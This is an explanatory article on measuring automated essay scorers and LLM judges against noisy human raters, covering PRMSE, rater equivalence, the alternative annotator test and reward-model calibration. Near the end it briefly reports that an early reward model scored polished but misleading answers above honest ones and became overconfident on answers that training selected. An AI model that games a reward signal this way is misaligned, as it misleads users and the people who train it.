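As raters get noisier, the correlation between two raters falls faster than the predictor's correlation with one rater, because two sets of ratings contain noise instead of one. The predictor therefore looks better by comparison. The table shows the correlation with the true scores that a predictor needs to pass each rule, if its scores have the same mean and spread as the ratings.

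| Correlation between two raters | Needed to reach 0.70 | Needed to keep the drop below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | impossible | 0.47 |
| 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

If two raters correlate at 0.40, a predictor that explains only 22% of the variance in true scores passes the drop rule, while a perfect predictor fails the 0.70 rule. Requiring a predictor to pass both rules would exclude both of these predictors.

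### A simulation with known true scores

The true scores of real essays are unknown, so Loukina, Madnani and colleagues tested these statistics on simulated data in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (2020). They drew 10,000 true scores with a mean of 3.84 and a standard deviation of 0.74, to match a real exam marked from 1 to 6. They then simulated 200 raters by adding random noise to the true scores and rounding to whole marks. The raters formed four groups of 50, with average within-group correlations between raters of 0.40, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80. The 25 simulated predictors also gave the true score plus random error, and their accuracy ranged from no better than guessing the mean to almost perfect.

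One predictor explained 80% of the variance in true scores. Its correlation with the average of two raters' scores was 0.69 for the noisiest raters and 0.86 for the most consistent ones, and its R-squared ranged from 0.43 to 0.71. The predictor's scores were the same each time, so a company could have rejected or deployed the predictor depending on which raters it hired.

The drop ranged from −0.05 to −0.30. It was negative because the predictor agreed with the raters more than they agreed with each other. The predictor's correlation was lowest with the noisiest raters, but its drop looked best there, at about 0.40 − 0.69 = −0.29.

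In another test, each predictor had its own pair of raters, as happens when research groups use different datasets. The correlation, QWK and R-squared picked out the worst predictors but couldn't reliably separate the rest. The drop ranked some nearly perfect predictors below some medium ones.

Averaging more ratings would solve the problem, but Loukina and colleagues estimate that stable results would take at least ten more ratings per essay, which is usually too expensive. The alternative is to correct the statistics for rater noise.

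### Correcting a correlation

Let $M$ be the predictor's score, $T$ the true score and $Y$ the mean of $k$ ratings. If the noise is unrelated to the predictor's scores, it makes the ratings more spread out without changing their covariance with $M$. As with the ceiling, this multiplies the correlation by the square root of the reliability, $\rho_k$, and dividing by that square root undoes the effect:

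$$\text{Corr}(M,T) = \frac{\text{Corr}(M,Y)}{\sqrt{\rho_k}}$$

Statisticians call this disattenuation. The simulation provides a check, because its true scores are known. The table uses the raters who correlated at 0.65.

| Quality of the predictors | Correlation with one rater | Divided by √0.65 | Actual correlation with true scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Low | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
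| Medium | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| High | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Perfect | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The reliability used in the correction has to be for the same number of ratings as the average that the predictions were compared with. For the noisiest raters, the correlation of 0.69 was computed against the mean of two ratings. That mean has a reliability of 0.57, so the corrected correlation is $0.69/\sqrt{0.57} = 0.91$. Dividing instead by the square root of 0.40, the reliability of a single rating, would give 1.09, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

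Like any correlation, a disattenuated correlation is not affected by errors in the mean or spread of the predictions. The poor predictors had a correlation of 0.71 with the true scores, but giving every essay the mean score would have been just as accurate.

### PRMSE

The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) applies the same idea to R-squared. It is the share of true-score variance that the predictor explains:

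$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{E[(M-T)^2]}{\text{Var}(T)}$$

Researchers can't observe $T$, but they can estimate both parts of the fraction. A single human rating $H$ is the true score plus noise, $e$, so $H - M = (T - M) + e$. Squaring this and averaging gives

$$E[(H-M)^2] = E[(T-M)^2] + \sigma_e^2$$

The product of the two terms averages to zero if the noise is unrelated to the predictor's errors. The variance of the ratings is also too large by the same amount, since $\text{Var}(H) = \text{Var}(T) + \sigma_e^2$. Subtracting the noise variance from both gives

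$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{E[(H-M)^2] - \sigma_e^2}{\text{Var}(H) - \sigma_e^2}$$

Suppose the ratings have a variance of 1.00, of which 0.35 is rater noise, and the predictor's mean squared error is 0.48. R-squared is $1 - 0.48/1.00 = 0.52$. Rater noise accounts for 0.35 of the error, or almost three-quarters. Subtracting it from both the error and the variance leaves an error of 0.13 and a true-score variance of 0.65, so PRMSE is $1 - 0.13/0.65 = 0.80$.

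Dividing R-squared by the reliability gives the same answer, $0.52/0.65 = 0.80$. Readers can therefore make the correction themselves if a paper reports both.

The mean squared error of a single examiner's mark is the noise variance, so its PRMSE in this example is $1 - 0.35/0.65 = 0.46$. The predictor is much closer to the average that many examiners would give than a single examiner's mark is.

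In the simulation, PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82 for the predictor whose R-squared ranged from 0.43 to 0.71. The correct value was 0.80. PRMSE also ranked the 25 predictors correctly when they were tested on ratings from different raters. When predictors are tested on the same ratings, PRMSE ranks them in the same order as R-squared because it subtracts the same noise from each.

PRMSE corrects for differences between raters but not for differences between sets of essays. Like R-squared, it is lower when the essays are closer together in quality.

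### How many essays need two ratings

Estimating the noise variance requires some essays with at least two ratings, but the others can have one. ETS publishes free software for the calculation, which Loukina and Madnani, in *Source code for rsmtool.utils.prmse*, set out in four steps:

1. Compute the variance of the ratings for each essay that has more than one. Average these variances, weighting each by its number of ratings minus one. This gives the noise variance, $V_e$.
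2. Estimate the true-score variance, $V_T$, from the spread of the essays' mean ratings, after subtracting the noise.
3. Estimate the predictor's squared error against the true scores, again after subtracting the noise.
4. Divide the squared error by $V_T$ and subtract the result from 1.

If essay $i$ has $c_i$ ratings with a mean of $\bar H_i$, and there are $N$ essays and $C$ ratings in total with an overall mean of $\bar H$, the formulas for steps 2 and 3 are

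$$V_T = \frac{\sum_i c_i(\bar H_i-\bar H)^2-(N-1)V_e}{C-\sum_i c_i^2/C} \qquad \text{MSE}_T = \frac{\sum_i c_i(\bar H_i-M_i)^2-N\,V_e}{C}$$

Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 essays with two ratings each, though 500 may be enough if the two raters' scores correlate above 0.65. The number of such essays matters, not their share of the total. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest PRMSE for equally good predictors across 50 different pairs of raters.

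| Correlation between two raters | 100 essays rated twice | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The essays with two ratings must be a random sample. If a company gets second ratings only for difficult essays, it will overestimate the noise, and PRMSE will usually be too high. In Texas, people re-marked a random 10% of answers, along with answers that the predictor was unsure about or flagged as unusual. Only the random 10% would be suitable for estimating the noise.

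A PRMSE above 1 implies a negative squared error, which is impossible. It happens when the estimated noise is larger than the predictor's observed error. In the simulation, some values were around 1.6 with 100 double-rated essays and the noisiest raters. Loukina and colleagues take any value above 1 to mean that the sample is too small. A plausible value, such as 0.95, is just as suspect if it comes from an equally small sample.

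### Pass marks for PRMSE

ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) suggests two thresholds for PRMSE. Above 0.95, a testing programme can mostly use the predictor and human raters interchangeably. Below 0.70, there is very little support for using the predictor. Between the two, the decision depends on how much other evidence supports the predictor's scores, how the test combines them with human marks, and how much harm errors could do.

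The 0.70 threshold for PRMSE comes partly from the older rules, but the old and new thresholds are equivalent only in a special case. If a predictor correlates 0.70 with one rating and its scores have the best possible mean and spread, its PRMSE is $0.70^2/0.70 = 0.70$ when two raters also correlate at 0.70, but $0.70^2/0.55 \approx 0.89$ when they correlate at 0.55.

Casabianca and colleagues studied what different values of PRMSE mean for students. They split PRMSE into three parts:

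$$\text{PRMSE} = c^2 - c^2(1-\gamma)^2 - \delta^2$$

Here $c$ is the predictor's correlation with the true scores, $\delta$ is the error in its mean, in standard deviations of the true scores, and $\gamma$ is the spread of its scores divided by the best possible spread. Developers can correct the mean and spread afterwards by rescaling the scores, but they can't raise the correlation that way.

The researchers used an English test for schoolchildren in which a predictor with a PRMSE of 0.986 marked one picture-description question. They deliberately worsened the predictor's scores in several ways and recalculated the results of 11,532 students. The table shows how many students kept the proficiency level they had with human marks when the test was shortened to 16 questions.

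| Scores on the picture question | PRMSE | Students at the same level |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.986 | 98.8% |
| Spread too wide | 0.678 | 98.7% |
| Mean too high | 0.661 | 92.2% |
| Random error added | 0.464 | 90.0% |

Scores with almost the same PRMSE changed the level of about 1% of students in one case and 8% in another, so a single PRMSE threshold can't guarantee a particular effect on students' levels. The effects were smaller on the full test, where the picture question counted for less.

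Casabianca and colleagues also cite a question with a PRMSE of 0.25, a QWK of 0.86 and a standardised mean difference of 0.01 as evidence that thresholds for other statistics don't carry over to PRMSE. But the three figures can't all describe the same scores and ratings. With means that close, a QWK of 0.86 requires an R-squared of at least 0.43, and removing rater noise to get PRMSE can only increase that. The figures probably come from different sets of answers or different versions of the scores.

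### Language models as graders

Wide use of generative AI in high-stakes tests is becoming more likely, according to Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025), in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, partly because developers no longer have to design so many features by hand. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, used PRMSE to test four language models on 822 answers from Massachusetts school tests. Each model saw the question, the marking scheme and example answers. Some of the results were:

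| Task | Model | QWK | PRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | GPT-5 | 0.951 | 0.946 |
| Science | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.831 | 0.855 |
| English, reading | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.890 | 0.941 |
| English, reading | GPT-5 | 0.785 | 0.755 |
| English, writing | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.778 | 0.694 |
| English, writing | GPT-5 | 0.495 | 0.231 |

GPT-5's results differ enough to suggest that it grades maths much better than writing. The exact values are less certain. On the reading task, the four models' published errors and PRMSEs imply a noise variance of about 0.40 and a rating variance of about 2.8. Sonnet 4's mean squared error was 0.54, so the correction attributes three-quarters of it to rater noise. This raises the share of variance that Sonnet 4 explains from about 80% to 94%.

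Sonnet 4 graded only 113 answers on that task, and Tian and colleagues don't say how many had two human ratings. Even if all of them did, the 95% confidence interval for the noise variance would be about 0.30 to 0.50, assuming the noise is roughly normal. Sonnet 4's PRMSE could then be from 0.90 to 0.98, before allowing for any other sampling error.

The models also failed to grade some answers. GPT-5 returned scores for 158 of the 262 science answers, and Haiku 4.5 for 255. If GPT-5 failed to grade the hardest answers, its results would look too good, and correcting for rater noise wouldn't fix that.

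### When the model makes the same mistakes as the raters

Both corrections depend on rater noise being unrelated to the predictor's errors. Resnick and colleagues argue that this assumption is generally unsafe, and show what can go wrong with items that have a right answer.

Suppose human raters label 1,000 items and get 900 right. A perfect classifier agrees with 900 of the labels. A worse classifier repeats all 100 of the raters' mistakes and makes 100 more on items the raters got right. It also agrees with 900 labels, but its true accuracy is only 80%. So 90% agreement is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 80% to 100%.

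Knowing how often the raters are right doesn't settle the matter. If labels are right with probability $l$ and a classifier with accuracy $a$ makes its errors independently, then for items with two possible labels

$$\text{agreement} = a\,l + (1-a)(1-l) \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{\text{agreement}-(1-l)}{2l-1}$$

With 90% agreement and labels that are right 90% of the time, the corrected accuracy is $(0.90-0.10)/0.80$, or 100%. The formula gives 100% for both classifiers, which is 20 points too high for the worse one.

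The same thing can happen with PRMSE. Writing $d = M - T$ for the predictor's error, the full equation for the observed squared error is

$$E[(H-M)^2] = E[d^2] + \sigma_e^2 - 2\,\text{Cov}(d,e)$$

If the predictor tends to be too high on the same essays as the raters, the covariance is positive, and subtracting all of the noise variance removes too much. With a covariance of 0.05 in the earlier example, the predictor's squared error against the true scores would be 0.23 instead of 0.13. Its real PRMSE would be 0.65, but the correction would still give 0.80. The ETS simulation can't show how often this happens, because it generated the predictors' errors independently of the raters' noise.

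A predictor can pick up one examiner's bias if that examiner always marks the same kind of essay. Suppose a strict examiner marks every essay on one topic, in both the training and test data. The predictor learns to give low scores on that topic, which reduces its squared error against the strict examiner's marks. When other examiners give second ratings, the correction treats their disagreement with the strict examiner as noise and subtracts that too, so the same bias lowers the predictor's corrected error twice.

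A bias that all examiners share, such as giving extra marks for length, is part of the true score, so the correction does not remove it. Suppose writing quality contributes 0.45 to the variance of the ratings, a length bias unrelated to quality contributes 0.20, and noise contributes 0.35. A predictor that learned both quality and the length bias perfectly would have a PRMSE of 1.00. As a measure of quality alone, it would explain only $1 - 0.20/0.45$, or 56%, of the variance.

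### Random assignment and what to report

The best way to address the objection is to assign raters at random. A predictor whose only input is the essay then has no information about whether the essay's next rater will be strict or generous. The covariance between the predictor's errors and the noise in new ratings is therefore zero on average, however the developers trained the predictor.

Random assignment solves the problem of a strict examiner, but not of a bias that all raters share. ETS therefore requires that raters get their essays effectively at random and that they aren't biased as a group. Checking for a shared bias requires outside evidence, such as marks from independent experts.

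How much a shared bias matters depends on what the predictor is for. Suppose the raters all prefer long answers. If they are a random sample of a chatbot's users, and the company wants to know which answers its users like, the predictor should learn that preference. If the ratings are supposed to measure whether a proof is correct, the same preference is an error. For subjective judgments, Resnick and colleagues prefer to score a predictor against individual raters, which the next section covers.

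Researchers should report raw and corrected figures together. Loukina and colleagues advise using PRMSE alongside other statistics. Readers who see an R-squared of 0.52 next to a PRMSE of 0.80 can tell that much of the result depends on the noise estimate. They also need to know the reliability, how many items have two or more ratings, and how the researchers assigned raters. True accuracy can be lower than the raw figure. In Resnick and colleagues' example, the worse classifier had 90% agreement but a true accuracy of 80%.

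## One rater, a panel, or a majority vote

When several people have rated each item, researchers can compare a model's prediction with one person's rating, the mean of the panel's ratings, or the panel's majority vote. The choice affects the model's score and can change which of two models looks better.

Suppose raters split 90 to 10 on one item and 60 to 40 on another. Model A matches the majority only on the first item, and model B only on the second.

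| | Agrees with raters on the 90/10 item | Agrees with raters on the 60/40 item | Score against a random rater | Score against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 40% | 65% | 50% |
| Model B | 10% | 60% | 35% | 50% |

Scoring against the majority vote treats the two models' mistakes as equal, even though A's mistake contradicts 60% of raters and B's contradicts 90%.

The choice matters less for ratings on a scale. If two people rate an answer 2 and 4 and a model predicts 3, the model's squared error is 0 against their mean but 1 against each person. Scoring against individuals adds the variance of the ratings around their mean, so Resnick and colleagues are not quite right to state that squared error is the same either way. But that variance doesn't depend on the prediction, so it raises every model's error by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. Correlations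 are also higher against a mean than against one rater, by the same factor for every model apart from sampling error.

### The case for scoring against one rater at a time

Resnick and colleagues argue that if people legitimately disagree, a model's value is the average benefit it gives to the population. If people benefit when the model's output matches their own judgment, that average is the model's expected agreement with a randomly chosen person. One rater's labels therefore give an unbiased estimate of this agreement. With several raters, researchers should score the model against each one separately and average the scores, which makes the estimate more precise without biasing it.

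A majority vote biases the estimate because it exaggerates whichever opinion is more common. If 60% of people would say yes to an item, a model that says yes agrees with 60% of them. But the majority vote is yes 65% of the time with three raters and 68% with five. As the panel grows, the model's measured agreement approaches 100%, although the model and the population haven't changed.

This bias can reverse the ranking of two models. In one of the paper's examples, 90% of people say yes to 35% of the items, and 30% say yes to the rest. A model that always predicts yes matches a random person's answer 51% of the time, and one that always predicts no matches it 49% of the time. Against the majority vote of three raters, the first model scores 48% and the second 52%. Larger panels widen the second model's false lead.

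The argument depends on defining value as average agreement. If an exam board treats the majority verdict of three examiners as final, a student who wants to know the result needs a prediction of that verdict, so the majority vote is the right reference.

### When there is a right answer

Resnick and colleagues base their advice on whether each item in the task has an objectively right answer and whether an error does the same harm however obvious the item was. They call the second property equanimity.

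They recommend scoring against one rater at a time if there is no objective answer, as with whether a joke is funny, or if there is one but mistakes on obvious items are worse. For example, a hospital might face more legal trouble for missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have spotted than one that only 60% would have. Scoring against individual raters gives more weight to obvious cases, though the researchers present it as a practical choice here and don't claim that it measures the harm exactly.

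A missed tumour harms the patient equally in both cases. Only the patient's actual condition matters then, so researchers should test the model against biopsies or later diagnoses if they can get them.

When each item has one correct label, disagreement between raters is error, and combining raters makes the most sense. Suppose half the items are positive, and raters correctly label 80% of the positive items and 70% of the negative ones. A model that is right 99% of the time would agree with a single rater on only 74% of items, but with the majority vote of five raters on 88%, which is much closer to its true accuracy.

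Resnick and colleagues prove that no finite panel is guaranteed to give the correct score, and that scoring two models against a larger panel can rank them wrongly even when scoring them against a single rater ranks them correctly. In their example, the right answer is the one most raters would give, but on 40% of the items that majority is only 54%.

| Reference | Better model | Worse model |
|---|---|---|
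| The truth | 74.0% | 64.0% |
| One rater | 61.5% | 61.4% |
| Majority of three | 63.1% | 63.3% |

Scoring against the majority of three raters puts the models in the wrong order. By the same calculation, a panel of five also gives the wrong order and a panel of seven gives the right one. Scoring against a single rater gives the right order, but the measured gap is less than 0.1 percentage points, which an ordinary test set is far too small to detect. The true gap is ten points, and almost none of it shows up when the reference is a single rater or the majority of three.

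The researchers conclude that no panel size has a theoretical justification in this situation. They think the situation is uncommon, because objective facts usually come to light eventually. That seems optimistic for tasks such as checking a long report for factual errors, where establishing the truth can cost far more than asking five people. They advise obtaining true answers for at least a sample of the items.

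Ratings on matters of taste also contain some error. If 10% of raters click at random, the scores of 65% and 35% in the opening example become 63.5% and 36.5%, so model A stays well ahead.

### Rater equivalence

A score of 65% against a random rater doesn't show whether the model is better than the people it might replace. Resnick and colleagues propose converting the score into a number of people. A model's rater equivalence is the size of the smallest panel whose combined judgment predicts another rater at least as well as the model does. The calculation has five steps:

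1. For each item, set one rating aside as the label to predict.
2. Draw $k$ of the remaining ratings at random and combine them into one prediction.
3. Score these predictions against the ratings set aside, and average the result over many random divisions of the raters.
4. Repeat for different values of $k$ and plot the score against $k$. The researchers call this plot the power curve.
5. Score the model against the same set-aside ratings, and find where its score falls on the curve.

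Straight lines connect the curve's points for whole numbers of raters, so an equivalence of 1.96 corresponds to using two raters on 96% of items and one on the rest. If the model beats the largest panel the data allow, researchers can only report a lower limit on its equivalence.

The table shows the power curve for a dataset in which raters split 90 to 10 on half the items and 60 to 40 on the other half. Each panel's prediction is its majority vote.

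| Raters in the panel | Agreement with another rater |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.0% |
| 3 | 70.4% |
| 5 | 71.5% |
| 7 | 72.0% |
| 17 | 73.0% |
| Unlimited | 75.0% |

A model that agrees with another rater 70% of the time is equivalent to about three raters, and one that agrees 73% of the time is equivalent to about 17. Each rater added to a panel raises its agreement by less, so a small error in a good model's score can change its rater equivalence a lot. The estimate of rater equivalence also tends to be too high when there are few items.

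### Attacks, news and upvotes

Resnick and colleagues applied the method to three existing datasets. They scored the models and the panels with log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.

The first model estimates the probability that people will see a Wikipedia comment as a personal attack. Between 10 and 20 people labelled each comment. The model's rater equivalence was 4.24 with its original probabilities and 7.63 after calibration, which adjusted the probabilities to match how often raters saw an attack. Both figures have wide confidence intervals because they lie on a flat part of the curve.

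The model's developers reported that it did better than groups of three people but worse than groups of five. They used the majority vote of ten raters as the reference, and their sample included extra comments from blocked users. Resnick and colleagues scored the model against one rater at a time on a random sample of 2,000 comments, and they attribute their different result to the changes in reference and sample.

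The second model uses the language of tweets to predict whether people will call a news event "certainly accurate". Its rater equivalence was only 0.48. Someone could do as well by asking one person about 48% of the events and using the overall average for the rest.

That comparison makes the model look worse than it is, because one person's answer is also nearly useless for predicting the next person's. "Certainly accurate" made up 79.7% of ratings. The chance that the next person would choose it rose only to 81.4% after one person had chosen it, and fell to 73.1% after one person had chosen anything else. One rating therefore provides about 0.005 bits of information about the next one, compared with 0.0023 bits for the model. A rater equivalence should be reported with the raw scores of the model and the panels, so that readers can see whether the raters are a demanding standard.

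In the third case, people saw two images from Reddit and chose the one they preferred, and the predictor picked the image with more net upvotes. Its rater equivalence was 2.39, so asking three people would predict another person's preference better than the vote count, even though most of the images had received hundreds or thousands of votes.

### A weak panel makes the model look better

Rater equivalence depends on how well the researchers combine the panel's votes. An obvious method is to predict the share of the panel that chose each answer. If the panel has one member and she prefers the left image, this method predicts that everyone will. If the next person prefers the right image, the log loss is huge.

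With this method, small panels did worse than random guessing on the Reddit data, and it took 11.41 raters to match the vote count. With a better way of combining votes, it took 2.39, even though the predictor and the human votes were the same.

The better method is the Anonymous Bayesian Combiner, which learns from the other items in the dataset. If 90% of the other items with two yes votes and one no received a yes from the next rater, it predicts a 90% chance of yes for any item with those votes. Resnick and colleagues prove that, with enough items, no other way of combining the same anonymous votes does better under log loss.

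The Bayesian method treats raters as interchangeable, but the members of a real team can discuss the item and give more weight to whoever knows most about it. A real team could therefore do better than this method, so the method's rater equivalence could overstate the size of the real team that the model could match.

### Comparing a model fairly with people

Researchers often report that a model agrees with people more than people agree with each other. This comparison is misleading if they compare individual raters with each other but compare the model with the average of many raters, which is less noisy.

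Suppose two people's ratings correlate at 0.40. A model whose output correlates 0.60 with the true scores would have a correlation of 0.56 with the average of ten raters. It looks much better than a person, but it is slightly worse when both are compared with the same reference:

| Reference | Model | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Average of ten raters | 0.56 | 0.59 |

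A leave-one-rater-out comparison avoids the problem. Researchers remove one rater, then correlate both that person's ratings and the model's predictions with the average of the remaining raters. They repeat this for each rater and average the results. The removed rater's own ratings must stay out of the average because they would inflate that person's correlation. If three people rate each item with a reliability of 0.40, one person's ratings correlate at 0.48 with the average of the other two, but at 0.77 with the average of all three.

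*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* reports both the leave-one-rater-out correlation and the ceiling for a perfect predictor. The first is only the score of a typical person, although the paper calls both ceilings. In the example above, a typical person gets 0.59 against ten raters, while a perfect predictor would get 0.93. A model can score anywhere between the two even when nothing is wrong with the data.

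### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the leave-one-rater-out idea into a statistical test of whether a language model can replace human raters. They recommend at least three raters and say that 50 to 100 items are usually enough. The test works as follows:

1. Remove one rater. On each item, check whether the model or that rater agrees better with the remaining raters. For categories, this means the share who chose the same label. For numeric scores, it means the smaller root mean squared error.
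2. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the removed rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the rater's lead is significantly smaller than an allowance, $\varepsilon$. If so, the model "wins" against that rater.
4. Repeat for every rater, correcting for the number of tests so that no more than 5% of the wins are expected to be false.
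5. The model passes if it wins against at least half the raters.

The allowance reflects how much cheaper a model is than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. With this allowance, a model can be counted as beating a rater who performed better.

Suppose three experts label 100 items, and we compare the model with one expert by how well each agrees with the other two. The model agrees better on 15 items, the expert agrees better on 20, and they tie on 65. Counting ties for both, the model does at least as well on 80 items and the expert on 85, so the expert leads by 5 percentage points. The model wins with an allowance of 0.2 ($p = 0.006$) but not with an allowance of 0.1 ($p = 0.20$).

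The allowance largely determined the results in the paper's experiments. With values above 0.3, all four language models in that analysis passed on almost every dataset. With values below 0.05, they failed on all but one. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that researchers can justify, so before relying on a verdict, a reader should check what the allowance was and whether the researchers chose it after seeing the results.

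The test also loses the advantage of scoring against individuals. On each item, it records only who agreed better with the remaining raters, and ignores by how much. For yes/no labels and a large panel, the average lead works out as

$$\text{rater's lead} = \text{average share of raters in the majority} - \text{model's accuracy against the majority}$$

In the opening example, an average of 75% of raters are in the majority, and models A and B each match the majority on 50% of items. Both models trail the raters by 25 percentage points, so the test can't distinguish A from B, although A agrees with a random rater almost twice as often as B does. With an allowance of 0.2 and enough items, a model could pass by matching the majority just over 55% of the time, compared with 75% for a typical rater.

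To compare models, Calderon and colleagues recommend a different number, the average advantage probability. This is how often the model does at least as well as a randomly chosen rater. It is 70% for A and 55% for B, so it does separate them. But it counts every tie in the model's favour, and a value above 50% doesn't mean the model is better than a person.

The researchers tried six language models from 2024 on ten datasets. At least one model passed the test on nine of the datasets, though on one of those only when the prompt included worked examples. Overall verdicts could hide large differences within a task. On images of skin lesions, every model they tested passed for features involving colour but did poorly on the lesions' shape.

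A model can also get a high average advantage probability by matching a lopsided distribution of ratings. On SummEval, a dataset of rated summaries, the small model Mistral-7B had the highest average advantage probability but a correlation of only 0.12 with the human ratings. People gave 89% of the summaries a 5 for consistency, and Mistral also gave mostly 5s. The other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time.

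Nagl and colleagues used the test for their German law exams, and two LLM judges from different companies passed it on the human-written solutions. The sample was small, because each of the five blind reviewers marked an average of 27 solutions, even counting those written by language models. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least 30 items per rater for the usual version of the test.

### What "human-level" means

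Calling a model "human-level" could mean that it agrees with a random person as often as another person does, that it has a rater equivalence of at least 1, or that it passes the alternative annotator test with some allowance. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. The claim also depends on which people the model was compared with. Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could make a model pass by comparing it with careless raters, and they ask researchers to report how well the raters agree with each other.

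Items that people disagree about can also hide a model's mistakes. Suppose raters are unanimous on half the items and evenly divided on the rest. Two random raters then agree 75% of the time. A model that gets a tenth of the unanimous items wrong and guesses on the others agrees with a random rater 70% of the time. That is close to the rate between raters, even though the model makes mistakes on items where no rater does.

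*Beyond correlation* (2024) therefore recommends grouping items by how much raters agree and reporting the model's results for each group. If LLM judges matched the human majority, the gap between human–human and human–model agreement should disappear on items where people agree perfectly. The paper reports that the gap remained, and concludes that the judges looked similar to people largely because the labels were noisy.

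An overall figure can also hide differences between groups of raters. Suppose 80% of raters belong to one group and 20% to another. On each item, 90% of the larger group prefer answer A, but only 20% of the smaller group do. A model that always chooses A agrees with a random rater 76% of the time. Two random raters agree with each other 64% of the time, so the model appears better than a person at predicting a rater's choice. Yet the model agrees with members of the smaller group only 20% of the time, while those members agree with each other 68% of the time.

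Resnick and colleagues suggest calculating rater equivalence separately for each group, using ratings from its own members, though they don't do this in their case studies. To calculate it this way, researchers need to record which group each rater belongs to and collect enough ratings from each group. They can't do it with a dataset that contains only majority votes, because such a dataset leaves out the smaller group's ratings.

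## Calibration when people disagree

A model can match the majority on every item without showing how large the minority is. Its probabilities can show this if they are accurate. For every pair of answers, most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula to compute the probability that people prefer one to the other. Calibration is how closely such probabilities match how often people give the predicted response.

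### Checking a reward model's probabilities

To check calibration, researchers group test pairs by score gap. In each group, they compare how often people chose the higher-scored answer with the model's predicted probability, $1/(1+e^{-\text{gap}})$. When the gap is 1, people should agree with the model 73% of the time. The model is overconfident if they agree only 60% of the time, and underconfident if they agree 85% of the time. A reliability diagram plots the observed share against the predicted probability, so a perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal.

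Suppose someone doubles all the scores of a perfectly calibrated model. Its accuracy doesn't change, but its probabilities are now too extreme:

| Gap after doubling | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% |

Dividing every score by 2 would fix the problem. Temperature scaling, the standard fix, divides the scores by whatever number gives the lowest log loss on a separate set of labelled items. Adjusting probabilities after training nearly doubled the rater equivalence of the Wikipedia attack classifier.

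The check needs only one human choice per pair, because it averages over all the pairs in a group. For the same reason, it can't verify the probability for any single pair. If half the pairs in a group split people 96 to 4 and the other half split them 50 to 50, the average is 73%, and a model that predicts 73% for all of them passes. The groups also have to be large. At 73% agreement, the standard error is about 4 points with 100 pairs and 1.4 points with 1,000.

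*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports this check on Anthropic's early reward models. Crowdworkers talked with language models and picked the more helpful of two answers at each turn. In other conversations they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. Reward models trained only on the helpfulness choices were very well calibrated. Those trained on both kinds of choice were slightly under-confident, so people agreed with them a little more often than the formula predicted.

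These results applied to answers like those in the training data. On a separate set of comparisons, the largest model was confidently wrong three times, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above one that admitted ignorance. Bai and colleagues also warn that calibration gets worse at high scores. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one of the two to train a chatbot. The two models' scores for the chatbot's answers rose together at first, but later the model used in training gave higher scores than the other. It had become overconfident about the answers that training had selected for high scores.

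### Expected calibration error and majority labels

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses a reliability diagram into one number. Researchers sort $N$ items into groups by the probability the model gave its chosen answer, and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of items in group $b$, $\text{conf}_b$ is the model's average probability for its chosen answers, and $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of those choices that match the label. If several people rated each item, the label is usually their majority vote, which makes ECE misleading.

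Suppose that for every pair of answers in a test set, 70% of people prefer the same one. A model that gives that answer a probability of 70% matches the population exactly. But it always favors the majority's answer, so its accuracy against majority labels is 100%, and by ECE computed on those labels it is 30 points under-confident. A model that gives the answer a probability of 100% has an ECE of zero, even though 30% of people prefer the other answer.

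| Predicted probability | ECE against the population majority | ECE against individual raters |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.30 |

With a small panel, the result also depends on the number of raters. If 70% of the population prefers an answer, a majority of three raters will prefer it 78% of the time, and a majority of five will prefer it 84% of the time. The accurate model's ECE therefore rises from 0.08 with three raters to 0.14 with five, even though its probabilities are correct in both cases.

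*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Joris Baan and colleagues, 2022) argues against ECE. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) argues that the majority label is not a valid reference point when raters disagree, and proposes adjusting a model's probabilities towards the distribution of human judgments instead.

Comparing the model with individual ratings removes this problem, but ECE has other weaknesses. It is never quite zero on a finite sample. If every group has 100 ratings and a true share of 70%, even a perfect model will have an ECE of about 0.04, because the observed shares vary by chance.

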